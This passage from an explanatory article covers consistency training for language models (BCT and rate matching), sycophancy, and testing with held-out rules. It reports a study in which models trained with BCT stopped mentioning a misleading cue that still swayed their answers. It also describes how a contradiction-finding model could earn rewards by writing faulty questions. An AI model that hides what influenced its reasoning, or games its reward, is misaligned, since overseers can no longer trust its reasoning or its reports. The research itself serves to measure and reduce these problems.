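Before training, an answer had a 62% chance of being right, which rose to 71% if the pair agreed. After training, nearly every pair agrees, so agreement adds almost no information beyond the model's overall accuracy. The tester can't use it to distinguish the wrong answers to the 20 questions like B from the right answers to the other 80. The tester also can't tell from the agreement rate that accuracy has improved to 80%, since a collapsed model would agree with itself just as often.

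Keeping some rules out of training helps. If Gautam and colleagues hadn't run a second test with different wording, they might have concluded that ACT had almost eliminated sycophancy.

A held-out rule also loses value if developers use it to choose between models. If a company trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest violations, it has selected for passing that rule without training on it. The reasoning behind Africa and Mani's proposition also applies here, so choosing that version helps only if versions with fewer violations tend to make fewer errors.

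Paleka and colleagues suggested that a second model could look for checks that the first is likely to fail. But if the second model is rewarded for finding contradictions, it can also earn rewards by writing faulty questions. In the study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers rejected 17% of sampled rewordings as faulty. Training on faulty pairs would teach the first model to give the same answer to questions that have different answers. If the developer trains on the contradictions that the second model finds, the tester will need a different source of questions for the final test.

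Questions with known answers can expose false answers that are consistent with each other, which neither held-out rules nor invented ones can do. The early-stopping result shows that it may not take many such questions. They are most useful if they resemble the questions that nobody can check.

### When the model stops mentioning the cue

Consistency training can also make it harder to tell from a model's reasoning why its answer is wrong. BCT trains a model to repeat the response it gave to the clean prompt, and that response never mentions the misleading cue. The model may therefore learn to leave the cue out of its reasoning even when the cue still affects its answer.

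*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers used BCT to train both models on one kind of cue, an argument for a wrong option, and tested them on very hard exam questions with that cue and five others. In cases where adding a cue had switched a model's answer to the suggested wrong option, both models mentioned the cue much less often after BCT, for the trained cue and on average for the five new ones.

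Some of these switches happen by chance, because a model that is guessing may pick a different option each time. If BCT removed many of the switches that the cue caused, a larger share of the remaining switches would be due to chance, and in those cases the model would have no influence to mention. So part of the drop may not be concealment.

The proposed remedy, rate matching, trains only the behaviour that should change. Suppose a model picks a wrong option in 40% of samples when a cue in the prompt suggests it, and in 5% without the cue. The training rewards the model for bringing the 40% down towards 5% and doesn't score the rest of the response, so the model can still say that it noticed the cue. Rate matching doesn't strictly need a prompt without the cue, because it can pull the rates for several versions of a prompt towards their average.

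With this method, the models mostly kept mentioning the cues, though GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the trained one less often. Rate matching reduced the effect of the trained cue less than BCT did. On the new cues, the two methods did equally well with Llama, and only rate matching helped GPT-OSS-20B. Rate matching used much more computation per training question because it drew 128 samples of each version of the prompt, but it needed only 64 questions, compared with about 2,000 for BCT.

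Neither method made the models clearly more correct. On questions without a cue, Llama's accuracy was 13% before training, 16% after BCT and 18% after rate matching. For GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 11%, 14% and 10%. The researchers reported that all of these differences were within the margin of error.
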